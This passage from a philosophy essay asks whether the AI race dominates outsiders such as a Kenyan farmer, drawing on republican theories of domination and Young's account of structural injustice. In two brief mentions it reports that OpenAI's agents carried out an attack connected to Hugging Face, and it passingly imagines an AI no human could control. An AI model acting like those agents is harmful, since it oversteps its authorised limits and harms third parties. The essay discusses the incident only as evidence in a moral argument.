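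Arnold's definition also risks counting too many things as domination. Nothing forces most foreign companies, including those that might sell maize for less than the farmer does, to consider her interests. To avoid this problem, one would have to limit the complaint to serious threats, as Pettit does when he ties domination to basic liberties.

The case of AI may not require choosing between the definitions. The racers are under pressure, but unlike the guard, they still have real discretion over how much risk to take. Nothing reliably makes them use that discretion in outsiders' interests. So competition alone doesn't clear them of domination under either definition, although a developer could still argue that accidental harm isn't interference.

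Arnold adds that competition for workers doesn't reduce employers' political power, because governments fear that investors will take their money abroad. Similarly, a government that forced its AI developers to protect foreigners might expect to fall behind a country that didn't. The law that could make companies consider the farmer's interests is therefore under competitive pressure too.

### Two gunslingers and a bystander

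States may be at one another's mercy, even though they aren't at the mercy of customers. Schmidt's gunslingers live in a Wild West town where everyone is an incredibly good shot and nobody avenges or prosecutes a killing. People with equal power can usually keep each other in check because each can retaliate, but in this town anyone who is shot dies and can't shoot back. Everyone's survival therefore depends on everyone else's good will, which is why Schmidt thinks they dominate one another.

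In *Does domination require unequal power?*, MacRae replies that this kind of mutual dependence isn't domination. Two gunslingers have equal status, and each can look the other in the eye. If they still dominate each other, then domination no longer has much to do with mastery or servitude, and the idea no longer explains what is wrong with a kindly slaveholder or a decent husband in a patriarchal society. MacRae also thinks it would then be harder to say that domination is always objectionable. He accepts that someone could consistently take Schmidt's side, but only by changing the concept of domination more radically than most people in the debate have noticed.

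Pettit may be able to resist this, because he now distinguishes subordination from domination. He could say that the gunslingers dominate each other without either being the other's subordinate. MacRae quotes the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of domination as an "unjust imbalance of power", but the corresponding sentence in the entry's 2025 revision refers only to "unconstrained, unjust power". The gunslingers may have a complaint in any case. Bengtson (2022), in *Republicanism and/or Relational Egalitarianism?*, argues that people who want us to relate to one another as equals should also object to mutual domination.

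The United States and China are probably less exposed to each other than the gunslingers are. Each has weapons with which it could retaliate against an attack that used AI, and fear of retaliation is an external check. If AI one day made possible a first strike that left the victim unable to respond, the two countries would be in the same position as the people in Schmidt's town, but for now that is only a possibility. The two countries also aren't exactly equal. If the American lead is large enough to matter, even MacRae's view would allow that the United States might dominate China.

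The farmer is like a bystander without a gun. Schmidt and MacRae could agree that a gunslinger who can shoot the bystander whenever he likes dominates her, because she is much weaker than he is. His fear of the other gunslinger may explain why he keeps his gun drawn, but it doesn't make her any safer from him.

Their disagreement does affect what would help her. If domination requires unequal power, she could escape it by getting a gun as good as theirs, which for Kenya might mean having its own frontier AI developer. In the example with five developers, adding a sixth with the same 1% risk would raise the yearly chance of catastrophe from 4.90% to 5.85%. Her country could then be the others' equal, but she would be more likely to be killed. Schmidt could say that Kenya had only joined the mutual domination, and that it would be better for everyone to put the guns away.

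## Can a structure dominate when no agent does?

The gunslingers in Schmidt's town have power over one another partly because nobody there prosecutes a killing. In a well-policed city, a man with the same gun and aim would have less power, since he would probably go to prison for killing someone. So some of a gunslinger's power comes from the town. Republicans mostly agree about that, but they disagree about whether the arrangements that give people such power can themselves dominate anyone, and whether those arrangements could still do so if every gunslinger left.

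### Where power comes from and where it acts

Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, separates the source of domination from its site. The source is personal if someone's power comes from their own strength, money or weapons, and social if it comes from law or custom. The site is where the uncontrolled power acts. It may be between two agents, one of whom can interfere with the other at will, or it may be systemic, in the rules that fix what people can do. Combining the two sources with the two sites gives four modes of domination.

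| | Between agents | Systemic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal source | A lone gunman robs a passer-by | A gunman robs a passer-by, and an accomplice makes him keep to his own rule |
| Social source | A master owns a slave under the law | Courts impartially enforce discriminatory laws |

In the example with the accomplice, a gunman tells a passer-by to hand over his money or die. The accomplice stands next to the gunman with a rubber cosh and will hit him if he shoots someone who has paid. The victim now knows exactly what to expect. But he had no part in making the rule, and Blunt thinks it would be strange to say that the accomplice had put this right.

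Apartheid run strictly according to its own rules would be a larger case of the same kind. Lovett, who thinks reliable public rules are enough to prevent domination, would call such a regime unfair but not dominating. He doesn't want one word to cover every political evil. Blunt replies that Lovett looks only at how officials apply the rules and ignores how the rulers made them. Suppose a university official turns a student away because the law bars members of his church. She has no discretion, so Blunt calls her an "agent of domination", someone who upholds a dominating system, but not a "dominating agent". The dominating agents are the people who wrote the law without having to answer to those it excludes.

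Something similar could happen with AI if American law allowed training runs that exposed people abroad to a risk of up to 1%, and an honest agency strictly enforced the limit. Lovett might be satisfied with this, but on Blunt's view the farmer in Kenya would be like the victim of the gunman with an accomplice, since she would know what to expect but be unable to contest the rule. The agency's staff would be like the university official. Congress would be the dominating agent, so this would still be domination by an agent.

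Blunt also imagines a legislator who lays down apartheid laws and then dies. Machines that no one can reprogram enforce the laws, so even the privileged group can't change anything. He tentatively accepts that this might be "pure" systemic domination, but in 2015 he thought it too remote to worry about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Yanis Varoufakis's more concrete example of warehouses where algorithms assign the work and can cut people's hours or dismiss them. But somebody owns the warehouse and could presumably switch the algorithm off. The AI race is more like the warehouse, because living people keep it going. If its structure dominates outsiders, it has to do so through those people.

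### The mugger in the park

Gädeke explains how this might work with the example of a mugger who points a gun at someone in a park at twilight. She asks whom the mugger dominates in this seemingly clear case of being at another person's mercy. If being able to shoot is enough, he dominates everyone he has noticed, including a sunbather who hasn't seen him. If he dominates only the person at gunpoint, domination starts when he interferes, which contradicts republicans' central claim that unused power is enough for domination.

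Gädeke's solution is to look at what backs the mugger's power. Where the authorities catch and punish muggers, he relies on luck, and his power ends when someone who can stop him turns up. Gädeke calls this an opportunistic capacity to interfere. He threatens everyone in the park, but on her view he doesn't dominate any of them.

Now suppose that the mugger lives in a sexist society which tolerates the mugging of women, or even encourages it as proof that women are weak. Men who mug women generally get away with it. His power over women no longer depends on whether he is strong, whether his victim has learned self-defence or whether anyone is watching. This is a robust capacity, and Gädeke thinks it does amount to domination. He dominates the women he has noticed, but he doesn't dominate the men because he would be punished for shooting them, even though he could do it just as easily.

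Robust power needs other people's support. A mugger can count on getting away with mugging a woman only if witnesses look away and officials don't prosecute. Gädeke calls these witnesses and officials peripheral agents, though they may never threaten the woman themselves. So she thinks domination always involves at least three parties, except perhaps on an island with two inhabitants. She leaves aside deities and aliens so powerful that they would need nobody's support. An AI that no human could control might not need it either, but for now such an AI is only a possibility.

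Gädeke imagines a woman in this society who tries to escape by avoiding men altogether. She works at a helpdesk for women and lives in a women's community, so no man is in a position to interfere with her. She still sees advertisements that use women's bodies to sell cars, and men still comment on her looks in the street. If she objects, people treat her as the one with the problem. Gädeke calls this systemic domination. She thinks domination takes away a person's standing as someone whose voice counts, and the woman has already lost that. According to Gädeke, Pettit would say that the woman is only at risk of domination until she has, for example, a husband or a male employer.

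Gädeke denies that the system has any power beyond that of the people acting within it, and traces systemic domination to the everyday conduct of countless peripheral agents. This matters for the AI race because companies sometimes talk about the race as if it were itself a particularly ruthless competitor. If investors, officials and engineers all stopped acting on its norms, the race would have no power left to dominate anyone.

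### Institutions without masters

Rafeeq Hasan goes further in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, counting labour law as well as slavery among the institutions that dominate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that individuals as such never dominate. One of his reasons is that people may be unable to escape conditions in which someone could enslave them at any time. It would be odd to call a person free if any stranger could lawfully seize her tomorrow, even if she has no master today.

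Hasan adds that power dominates only if people treat it as legitimate, or, in the old legal phrase, if its holder acts "under color of right". A mob boss who collects protection money doesn't expect shopkeepers to think he is entitled to it, so on Hasan's view he doesn't dominate them. Even American slavery would have been an institution of "mere force" if nobody had ever regarded the slaveholders' power as legitimate in any way.

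Hasan's theory of domination seems to leave out some people it ought to cover. Blunt raises the problem against earlier philosophers who thought domination required official recognition. Traffickers hold people in debt bondage without any legal right to do so, and their victims can live just as slaves do. Hasan requires only social acceptance, so his theory can include traffickers whose communities approve of them, but not those who rely entirely on locks and threats. He could reply that mere force is also terrible but needs a different remedy, because there is no point in attacking the legitimacy of a power that no one considers legitimate.

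Hasan's condition would also have an odd result for AI. Suppose people everywhere came to believe nobody had the right to run dangerous training projects, but a few states continued them by force. On his view, the farmer might no longer be dominated, though she would be in as much danger as before.

### Norms that might exclude outsiders

Applying either theory to the race requires finding norms that mark outsiders as people whose objections need not be heard. In Gädeke's example of a sexist society, men treat a woman's refusal as part of flirting, so they don't take anything she says as a refusal. At least three norms might have a similar effect on the farmer.

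One is that each country has sole authority over the developers on its territory. People almost everywhere accept this, so it meets Hasan's condition. It is also robust, since even the most competent Kenyan regulators would have no authority over an American developer. Formally, every country has the same authority over companies on its own territory, but nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China. Similarly, a village rule that anyone with land beside the river may dam it would apply to everyone but be useful only to those who own such land.

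Still, the farmer could be given a hearing even though national jurisdiction keeps her from deciding. Countries sometimes let their neighbours object to pollution that crosses a border, without giving up their authority. So something else must explain why nobody has to listen to her about AI.

A better candidate is the practice of making safety decisions without giving foreigners a say. At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives and boards decide which risks are acceptable, and nobody represents the farmer. If she wrote to object to a training run and got no reply, few people would think the company had broken a rule or even been rude. This is fairly close to what Gädeke describes, because everyone involved would have taken for granted, even before she wrote, that her objection carried no weight.

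The company might not reply to a letter from Ohio either, and the farmer's nationality isn't why it ignores her. But the person in Ohio can also write to a member of Congress, who could do something about it, while the farmer can write only to a government with no authority over the company. Her exclusion seems to result from two norms together: companies have to listen to the governments that regulate them, and those governments have to listen mainly to their own citizens.

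The remaining candidate is the widely repeated claim that slowing down means losing. It resembles the norm about flirting because people who accept it can turn almost any objection into a reason to carry on. If the farmer says that the technology could kill her, they can answer that this makes it even more important to stop a careless rival from building it first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Christopher Lebron's view that dominators differ from harmless superiors because they control "legitimizing myths" that hide their domination. A developer that had persuaded everyone that slowing down means losing might be a good example of such a dominator.

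But people use the claim against objectors of every nationality, including the companies' own employees, so it doesn't single out outsiders. The pauses of 2026 have also made it less convincing. It probably explains why the race continues better than it explains why the farmer has no say in the race.

Gädeke suggests another way to reach a similar conclusion, one that doesn't depend on a norm excluding outsiders. She thinks domination is everywhere in an imagined state of nature because there are no institutions to make people equals. This lack of institutions systematically favours the strong, and people could end it by creating some. International politics is partly like this, since Kenyans have no effective institution through which to restrain a foreign developer.

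This simpler argument also applies to trade and fishing, where powerful countries had the same advantage over weak ones long before anyone built a frontier model. A republican may accept that they dominated weak countries then too. If so, the farmer's complaint about AI is one instance of a complaint about how the world is organised, and slowing the race would not remove its cause. Gädeke also warns that real situations rarely lack norms altogether. European colonialism, for example, relied on the norms of racial capitalism, although people have often described colonial settings as states of nature.

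### A danger that everyone shares

An AI catastrophe might kill the executives as well as the farmer. This shared risk seems to count against any claim about unequal status. In a society that tolerates violence against women, men don't face the same danger, and the difference helps show that women have a lower standing.

But people can be in equal danger and still have unequal standing. Suppose a ship without lifeboats is sailing through ice, and the captain lets the first-class passengers vote on how fast to go but doesn't ask anyone in steerage. Everybody drowns if the ship hits an iceberg, so the passengers in steerage are in no more danger than those in first class, but they still have good reason to complain about being left out of the vote. Gädeke could agree, because she thinks domination depends on the position people are in rather than the harm they suffer.

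Developers' wish to survive gives outsiders some protection, but it doesn't make outsiders' objections count. In the same way, a ship captain's fear of drowning makes everyone on board safer, including the ship's cat, which has no standing.

A more serious problem is that the vote may not be worth much. If the captain usually ignores the first-class passengers too, those in steerage lose little by being left out. Most American citizens have very little influence over AI companies, and most Chinese citizens probably have less. So the farmer has slightly less standing than an ordinary American, and both have much less than the few people who approve training runs.

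That larger difference may not be one of status. A captain normally decides alone how fast to sail, and passengers don't find this insulting, because a captain who sails recklessly can lose his licence. Giving the decision to a few people is a problem only if nobody else can hold them to account. At present Americans can do so only weakly, and the farmer almost not at all.

"Unequal status" must also mean something different from what the philosopher Niko Kolodny calls subordination. As Pettit explains, Kolodny thinks people can be subordinate only to other individuals with whom they have a genuine relationship, and only if their inferiority registers with them in some way. In Kolodny's view, ranking a person below a company would be a kind of category mistake. The farmer has never dealt with an AI executive and may never have thought about one, so she isn't anybody's subordinate in this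 sense. She could still lack standing in Gädeke's sense, which depends on how norms position people rather than on how they feel about one another.

Outsiders probably have a lower status in decisions about AI, because nobody with authority over the developers has to listen to them. The possibility of catastrophe makes this inequality matter more but does not cause it.

### Structures that help agents dominate

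Pettit and Lovett could accept nearly all of this and still hold the facilitation view that structures only help agents to dominate. In a passage that appears in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, Pettit even allows that people may have dominating power because of how a society is organised, without wanting or approving of it.

Blunt recounts an example that Lovett uses to argue that structures can't dominate people on their own. On an island where slavery is legal, the slaveholders suddenly realise that owning people is wrong, and they all sail away for good. Nobody repeals the law. Lovett thinks it makes no sense to say that the slaves are still dominated, because no one is left who can interfere with them.

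Domination also seems to require something that could choose differently. A slave has to worry that his master may change his mind, but the law of slavery can't make choices. We can still say that slavery itself dominates in a derived sense, just as we call a climate healthy because the people who live in it stay well. Similarly, we could call the AI race dominating because it gives certain companies and states power over outsiders. But it would be a mistake to look for a power that the race has in addition to theirs. Gädeke seems to concede this when she says that the system has no power beyond its members, so a critic may wonder what she has added.

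On the facilitation view, people can still have someone to complain to when no one has wronged them. Pettit discusses workers whose hard-earned skills a new technology makes useless. There may be no offender, but if their state could help them and doesn't, they can properly complain to the state, even if it is only a bystander. He warns against turning every complaint into an indictment, since he thinks politics should be more about rebuilding institutions than about finding culprits.

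This is sensible, but it works less well for the farmer than for the workers. Pettit has in mind a state and its own citizens, but only foreign states could fix the farmer's situation.

The other worry is that the idea of structural domination could apply too widely. Grammar limits what people can say, traffic law makes them drive on one side of the road, and the price of maize limits what the farmer can buy. No individual can change any of these at will. If they all count as domination, the word covers every constraint of social life. Requiring a dominator is one way to avoid this.

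### How structural theorists answer

Gädeke would reject most of these examples. She points out that language constrains people but also enables them to communicate, and that every speaker has some part in shaping it. Language doesn't usually empower one group by disempowering another, and the same seems true of driving on the left. Her test may not give a clear answer about the price of maize, because markets often favour people who already have money.

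She also thinks that Pettit's own view is the one that counts too much as domination, because it implies that an ordinary criminal with a gun dominates everyone in the park he has noticed. Kolodny has made a related objection. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks republicans accept both "will universality", the idea that any will can dominate, including a group's, and "possibilism", the idea that the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination. Together, these ideas lead back to Dowding's problem of coalitions that might form. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, argues that Gädeke's account includes neither idea, and that some of Kolodny's objections therefore lose their force if republicans adopt it.

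Pettit repeats his answer that a group can dominate only if it actually exists. He also still holds that a mugger dominates, since even a person with little general power may have an opportunity to interfere with someone. So there are two ways to avoid concluding that domination is everywhere. Pettit requires an agent who already exists, while Gädeke requires norms that support the agent's power.

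The choice matters for AI. Suppose a thief steals a model that he could use to attack the farmer's bank, and police in every country are looking for him. On Pettit's view, he may well dominate her for as long as he is free. On Gädeke's view, he doesn't dominate her, any more than a mugger would. A respectable developer that exposes her to a risk of catastrophe is different, because its own government protects it, investors fund it and nobody is looking for its directors. If exposing her to that risk counts as interfering with her, the developer's power over her is robust in a way that the thief's isn't. The farmer does seem to have a distinct complaint about a danger that respectable people support, but the thief's victims might reasonably think that Gädeke undervalues their complaint.

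The empty island is less of a problem for Gädeke than it may seem, because she can agree with Lovett that the domination there has ended. If only the former slaves are left and none of them acts on the old law, there are no peripheral agents. Suppose instead that the slaveholders leave but the other free inhabitants stay, and still refuse to trade with the former slaves, hear their evidence in court or let them vote. No one owns the former slaves any more, and perhaps none of their neighbours could do much to them alone, but on Gädeke's view they would still be dominated. Lovett might find a latent team among the neighbours. If he didn't, he would have to say that the former slaves were no longer dominated, which is harder to believe here than in the case of the empty island.

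A structure can therefore dominate people when no particular agent does, but only while other people sustain it, as many do in the AI race. This does not excuse a company, because anyone who helps sustain the structure is at least a peripheral agent, and a leading developer is usually more than that.

### Blaming agents and changing structures

Orlando Lazar takes a middle position in *Up Close and Personal*, which is about domination at work. He agrees with Pettit that only agents dominate, and with the structural theorists that politics should concentrate on structures. Some of these theorists, such as Alex Gourevitch, say that every owner of productive property dominates every worker, because the owners together defend a system in which workers need a boss. Lazar replies that this makes it hard to limit who counts as a dominator, since someone who writes defences of capitalism for a think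 tank supports the system too. He would say that such people cause domination without dominating. He also argues that employers remain dominators under market pressure, because they still have acceptable alternatives to squeezing their workers as hard as they can.

He uses nineteenth-century English marriage law to illustrate the difference between dominating someone and deserving blame. A husband who campaigns against the law still dominates his wife, because the law gives him power over her whether he wants it or not. A bachelor who defends the law dominates no wife but deserves more blame. Similarly, an executive who works hard to make her company safer might belong to an organisation that dominates outsiders, while a commentator who cheers on the AI race dominates nobody but may deserve more blame than she does.

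Lazar also considers the towns that competed to attract a new Amazon headquarters by cutting taxes and regulations. Amazon did not yet have power over most of them, so there was no personal domination. He thinks opponents of personal domination can still object, because the towns were inviting a dominator in. The same objection would apply to a country that weakened its safety laws to attract an AI company.

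This approach is attractive to outsiders. The farmer could say that a developer dominates her, as the agent-centred view allows, and still work to change the laws that let it ignore her. She wouldn't have to decide whether those laws also dominate her.

Lazar objects to structures because they cause personal domination, so the objection requires someone who dominates. At work, it is easy to say who dominates the workers. With AI, the developers don't want a catastrophe, and accidental harm may not count as interference. If it doesn't, the rules that let a developer expose the farmer to an accident aren't helping it to dominate her, and Lazar would have no reason to object to them on that ground. Gädeke would, because on her view the farmer is already dominated if the norms deny her a say, whether or not anyone interferes with her. Someone who rejects Gädeke's view and also thinks that accidents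 aren't interference would have to explain what is wrong with the farmer's situation without calling it domination.

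## If the race is unjust but dominates no one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people accept that laws, norms and institutions can be unjust, but they dispute whether "domination" is a useful word for the injustice. Someone who thinks the race is unjust but dominates no one could therefore say that the farmer in Kenya suffers a structural injustice, Iris Marion Young's term for unjust vulnerability that many people produce while acting within accepted rules. On this view, it is wrong that she lives in danger from a race she has no part in, but she has no master, and calling her dominated adds nothing to the complaint. This view is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether accidents count as interference, or whether the racers are a team.

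### A mother looking for a flat

*Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who has to move because a developer has bought her building to turn it into condominiums. She spends more than three hours a day on the bus to and from her job as a sales clerk in a suburban mall, so she looks for a flat closer to work. A letting agent goes out of his way to help her, but the few flats near the mall are too expensive. Most of the suburban flats she can afford are on the other side of the city, so she spends her savings on the down payment for a car. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from her job. Then she learns that she must pay a deposit of three months' rent, as tenants there usually do. She no longer has the money and may soon be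 homeless.

Young thinks Sandy isn't at fault. She doesn't think the trouble is bad luck either, like being struck by lightning, because anyone could predict that a housing market like this one would leave some people without a decent home. Nor does she blame the landlord who sold the building. Law and custom don't expect him to find Sandy another flat, and if they did, landlords would have more say over who lives where. Young does think landlords who discriminate or neglect their buildings deserve blame for that, but the shortage would remain even if every landlord behaved well.

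She borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's word "counter-finalities" for results that nobody intends and that may defeat what everyone was trying to do. An AI catastrophe would be an extreme example, since it might kill the people who caused it.

### What Young means by injustice and domination

*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) gives the fullest definition of structural injustice. It exists when people's actions within institutions combine to put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and exercise their capacities. The same processes enable others to dominate or give them access to abundant resources. A threat is enough, so the farmer can complain before anything has happened to her. Meanwhile, investors, engineers and customers gain from the work that endangers her.

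Since this definition mentions domination, Young can't have meant structural injustice simply as a substitute for it. Her earlier book *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) counts people as dominated if others can set the conditions of their action, either directly or through the structural consequences of what those others do, and they can't do the same in return. The racers' conduct plausibly affects the farmer through its structural consequences. So in 1990, Young would probably have said that outsiders are dominated, a view closer to Gädeke's than to Pettit's.

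Anyone who holds that the race is unjust but dominates no one therefore has to combine Young's account of injustice with someone else's narrower account of domination, and base the injustice on the threat of deprivation alone. McKeown's revision of Young's theory in *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice* doesn't easily support this view, because she calls social structures unjust when they result in the oppression or domination of certain groups. Someone who followed her and denied that outsiders were dominated would have to show that they were oppressed.

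Deprivation is a plausible basis for the complaint, but it fits some dangers better than others. Young objects to how structures treat people in different positions, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would treat the farmer and the executives alike. Before such a catastrophe, though, the farmer shares the executives' danger but not their gains. Smaller disasters would also harm people unequally. If an AI system disrupted banks around the world, an executive would probably get her money back sooner than the farmer. The Blog of the APA's *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025) makes a similar point about Sandy, whose insecurity is especially hard to justify in a rich society where others benefit from the practices that cause it.

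Calling the race a prisoner's dilemma doesn't by itself show that it is unjust. In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim argue for a structural approach to governing AI, which they say needs both a structural explanation of what happens and a theory of justice with which to judge it. The racers offer something like the explanation when they talk about competitive pressure, but even an accurate description of that pressure doesn't establish whether the race is just.

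People in California may owe the farmer justice even though they don't share a political community with her. John Rawls and David Miller held that obligations of justice apply only among members of one political community, and that we owe foreigners only more basic moral respect. Young thinks the obligations come before the political institutions. People first affect one another through trade and other shared practices, and they then need institutions because those dealings can go badly. Since such practices now cross borders, so do obligations of justice. Her examples mostly involve cooperation, as when a shopper buys a shirt that a worker abroad has sewn, and the farmer doesn't cooperate with AI companies like that. But Young's reason seems to apply to the farmer too, because the companies' conduct can profoundly affect the conditions in which she lives.

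### How far the race resembles a housing market

The comparison with Sandy depends on who contributes to the injustice and what they could do about it.

| | Sandy's housing market | The AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contributors | Thousands of buyers, renters, lenders, builders and planners | A few leading companies and two main states, with many investors, suppliers and customers behind them |
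| Knowledge of the danger | Many have little idea how they contribute | The leading companies write policies about the catastrophes their models might cause |
| Power to change the rules | Small for most people, larger for officials and big property firms | Great for the host states and considerable for the leading companies |
| Acceptance of the conduct as normal | Almost complete | Partial, since executives and employees have publicly called the pace dangerous |

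The customers and small investors in the AI race are much like the buyers and renters in Sandy's city. Someone who pays for a chatbot adds a little to a company's revenue and may never think about who bears the risk. Unlike those buyers and renters, racers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have written policies on catastrophe, and they can ask governments to change the rules and expect an answer.

Young's discussion of sweatshops comes closer. Factory owners in poor countries say they can't afford higher wages or better ventilation because competitors would undercut them. She takes this excuse fairly seriously, because many of these owners are close to insolvency and have little power in a huge system. The American retailer J.C. Penney, for example, had contracts with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. She also describes the usual remedy, in which the state sets minimum standards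 for everyone so that unscrupulous employers can't undercut decent ones. AI companies that call for common safety standards are asking for much the same thing.

But the leading AI companies are more like the famous brands than the small factories. According to Young, the brands usually make large profits, while firms further down the supply chain face harsher competition. AI companies may not be profitable in the same way, but they attract enormous investment and governments listen to them, so they are making the factory owner's excuse from a much stronger position.

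Another difference is that people can trace some of the harm to particular developers. Young thinks it is usually impossible to say whose action caused which part of a structural injustice, and Jude Browne, writing in the same book as McKeown, suggests that this could be the defining feature of structural injustice. Yet it wasn't hard to connect the attack on Hugging Face with OpenAI, and each developer in the five-developer example has its own 1% risk. The pressure to race is much harder to trace. If a company releases a model too early, nobody can say how much of its haste came from a rival's announcement, how much from its investors and how much from a politician's speech. So structural injustice seems to describe the pressure on the developers better than the danger each of them creates.

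### Finding a culprit and changing the process

Young distinguishes two ways of holding people responsible. Under the liability model, we look for an agent whose action caused a harm, check that it acted voluntarily and knew what it was doing, and then blame it, punish it or make it pay compensation. The agent may be a company. Strict liability, which applies even to harm that nobody could have prevented, belongs to the same model because it picks out a particular agent. The model treats the harm as a departure from a normal, acceptable state of affairs, and finding one party guilty usually clears the others.

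Under Young's social connection model, the normal state of affairs may itself be the problem. Everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. No contributor can change the process alone, so they can meet this responsibility only by acting with others. Young notes that campaigners against sweatshops rarely ask for a factory to close, because two more would probably open elsewhere. AI companies give a similar reason for not leaving the race.

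The responsibility also leaves people fairly free to decide how to meet it. A duty specifies what people must do, whereas a responsibility in Young's sense specifies a result to work towards. An engineer might press her employer for better safeguards, campaign for a treaty or help to organise her colleagues.

Young wants to keep liability alongside the social connection model. She thinks factory owners who break labour laws should be punished, and that convicting them doesn't clear the brands that buy from them. Similarly, if a company's AI emptied the farmer's bank account, the farmer could demand compensation from that company, and its rivals would still share responsibility for the pressure it worked under. But a claim for compensation usually comes after the harm, which would be too late if the harm was a catastrophe. People who fear a catastrophe therefore have a good reason to want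 the social connection model as well, because it is forward-looking.

On Young's view, victims can share this responsibility. Garment workers have the most to gain from better factories, and they know things about the factories that outsiders don't. The farmer fits this view less well, because Young bases responsibility on contributing to a process, and the farmer contributes almost nothing to the AI race.

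### Deciding who should do what

This could easily make everyone responsible for everything, since most people contribute to many unjust processes. Young admits that nobody can work on all of them. Her 2003 lecture offered connection, power, privilege and interest as guides to what each person should do. The final list, in her unfinished last book, *Responsibility for Justice*, replaces connection with collective ability, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

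Power matters because people with limited time should work where they can make the most difference. In the AI race, this puts the American and Chinese governments first and the leading companies next. Marin gives power a larger role in *Structural Responsibility*, arguing that people are responsible for unjust structures because they have the power to transform them from within. Since powerful people often like things as they are, Young also asks those with some influence over the powerful to pressure them. A large investor or a senior researcher could do this more easily than most voters.

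People can be privileged without having power. A wealthy flat buyer benefits from Sandy's housing market but has little control over it. Young thinks such people should do more than others because they can adapt to change without serious hardship, not because they are to blame. An early employee of an AI company who has become rich from its shares could also adapt to a slower race without serious hardship, even if she has no say in how fast the company moves.

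Young uses "interest" to mean what people stand to gain or lose from change. Those who gain most from an injustice are often the ones best able to end it, so she wants its victims to have particular influence over reform. She cites research on factories which found that inspection schemes run by employers often fail, or even harm workers, if the workers have no meaningful part in them. The same could happen with the evaluators whom AI companies have promised to admit, since the farmer has no part in choosing them or deciding what they look for. However, a garment worker knows which fire exits are blocked, while the farmer knows nothing comparable about a training run, though she does know how her village would manage if the phone network failed.

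Collective ability is the capacity to organise with others for change. The employees who signed the letter evidently had some, because they worked for a few companies and could find one another. The farmer might belong to a cooperative that could lobby her own government, but the cooperative would have no obvious way to pressure an American developer.

These guides point to different people in Sandy's city, but in the AI race, power, privilege and collective ability all point mainly to the same few companies and governments. That makes it easier to say who should act, but harder to see why those companies and governments should escape blame if they don't.

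### Whether refusing to blame lets people off

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's last book, raised this objection to the social connection model in general. Suppose a company had a responsibility to work for common safety rules in 2026 and did nothing. In 2027 Young would tell it to start now, and if it still did nothing, she would tell it the same in 2028. The company could put the work off every year and never be blamed for it. Nussbaum thought that someone who fails to meet a responsibility in time deserves blame. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* makes a related complaint. It accepts that Young's model rightly directs Americans towards abolishing the "war machine" behind unjust wars, but argues that the model plays down their culpability for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the war in Iraq.

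Young's own defence is that people who feel accused tend to look for excuses or for someone else to accuse, instead of cooperating. Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, quotes her term for this, "blame-switching". AI companies have plenty of opportunities for it, since each can point to its rivals and all the American ones can point to China. But this is an argument about what blame achieves, and people may deserve blame even when it does no good. Blame may also do some good. OpenAI tightened its security in 2026 after its agents' attack publicly embarrassed it, and public criticism may have been part of the reason.

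A better defence is to separate blame for an injustice from blame for doing nothing about it. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Young allowed people to criticise one another for doing too little, or for doing things that didn't work. So she could say that the company wasn't to blame for the race in 2026 but was to blame by 2028 for two years of inaction. This gives Nussbaum most of what she wanted. This distinction would be hard to apply to thousands of flat buyers, whose efforts nobody records, but much easier with a handful of companies. It would also distinguish a company that tried to organise common rules and failed from one that lobbied against them.

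Guljar defends Young differently, by proposing "transformative sanctions". These penalties are meant to disrupt an unjust structure, and their justification doesn't depend on what anyone deserves. A government might, for example, fine every developer that refused to join a common safety scheme, including those whose models had harmed nobody. This would take away the advantage of waiting, which is Nussbaum's main worry. But a company could reasonably object to a penalty unrelated to any wrongdoing on its part, and Guljar accepts that the procedural safeguards need more work.

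### Pure, avoidable or deliberate

McKeown thinks Young's theory pays too little attention to power. She disagrees that nobody is at fault in Sandy's case. Structures give people incentives but don't determine what they do, and the powerful have more "elbow room". A landlord could charge less, and a government could do much more. She cites Matthew Desmond's study of evictions in Milwaukee, which reports that about 90% of landlords in American housing courts have lawyers and about 90% of tenants don't. A legal aid programme in the South Bronx between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86% of its cases. If such a simple measure can keep most of these families in their homes, it is hard to say that nobody could prevent their homelessness.

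McKeown therefore divides structural injustice into three types. It is pure if nobody intends or can foresee it and no agent can remedy it. It is avoidable if people can foresee it and some agents could remedy it but fail to. It is deliberate if powerful agents could remedy it but intentionally keep it going because they benefit. She counts housing deprivation as avoidable and sweatshops as deliberate, and doubts that any injustice is pure, though climate change might be. She thinks the powerful agents in avoidable and deliberate cases are morally responsible, not just responsible in Young's blameless sense.

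The AI race isn't a pure injustice, because the racers themselves have predicted the danger. Whether it is avoidable depends on what needs a remedy. If the injustice is the total risk, no single company or state can remove it, and the racers may not yet be able to do so together. A company could then argue that the case is closer to climate change than to housing. But if the injustice includes outsiders having no say and no reliable claim to compensation, each host state could partly remedy that alone. The United States, for example, could let foreigners sue its developers without waiting for China. Each company could also reduce the risk it creates. So the race is mostly an avoidable injustice, even if nobody can yet avoid all of it.

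The case for calling it deliberate is weaker. A clothing brand that wants cheap labour needs workers who are too vulnerable to refuse low pay, so its plan would fail if they became secure. An AI company doesn't need the farmer to be in danger, and would presumably be pleased if someone made her perfectly safe at no cost to the company. But safety costs money, and a company that lobbied to stop foreigners from suing it would be deliberately leaving her without a remedy, even though it didn't want her to come to harm.

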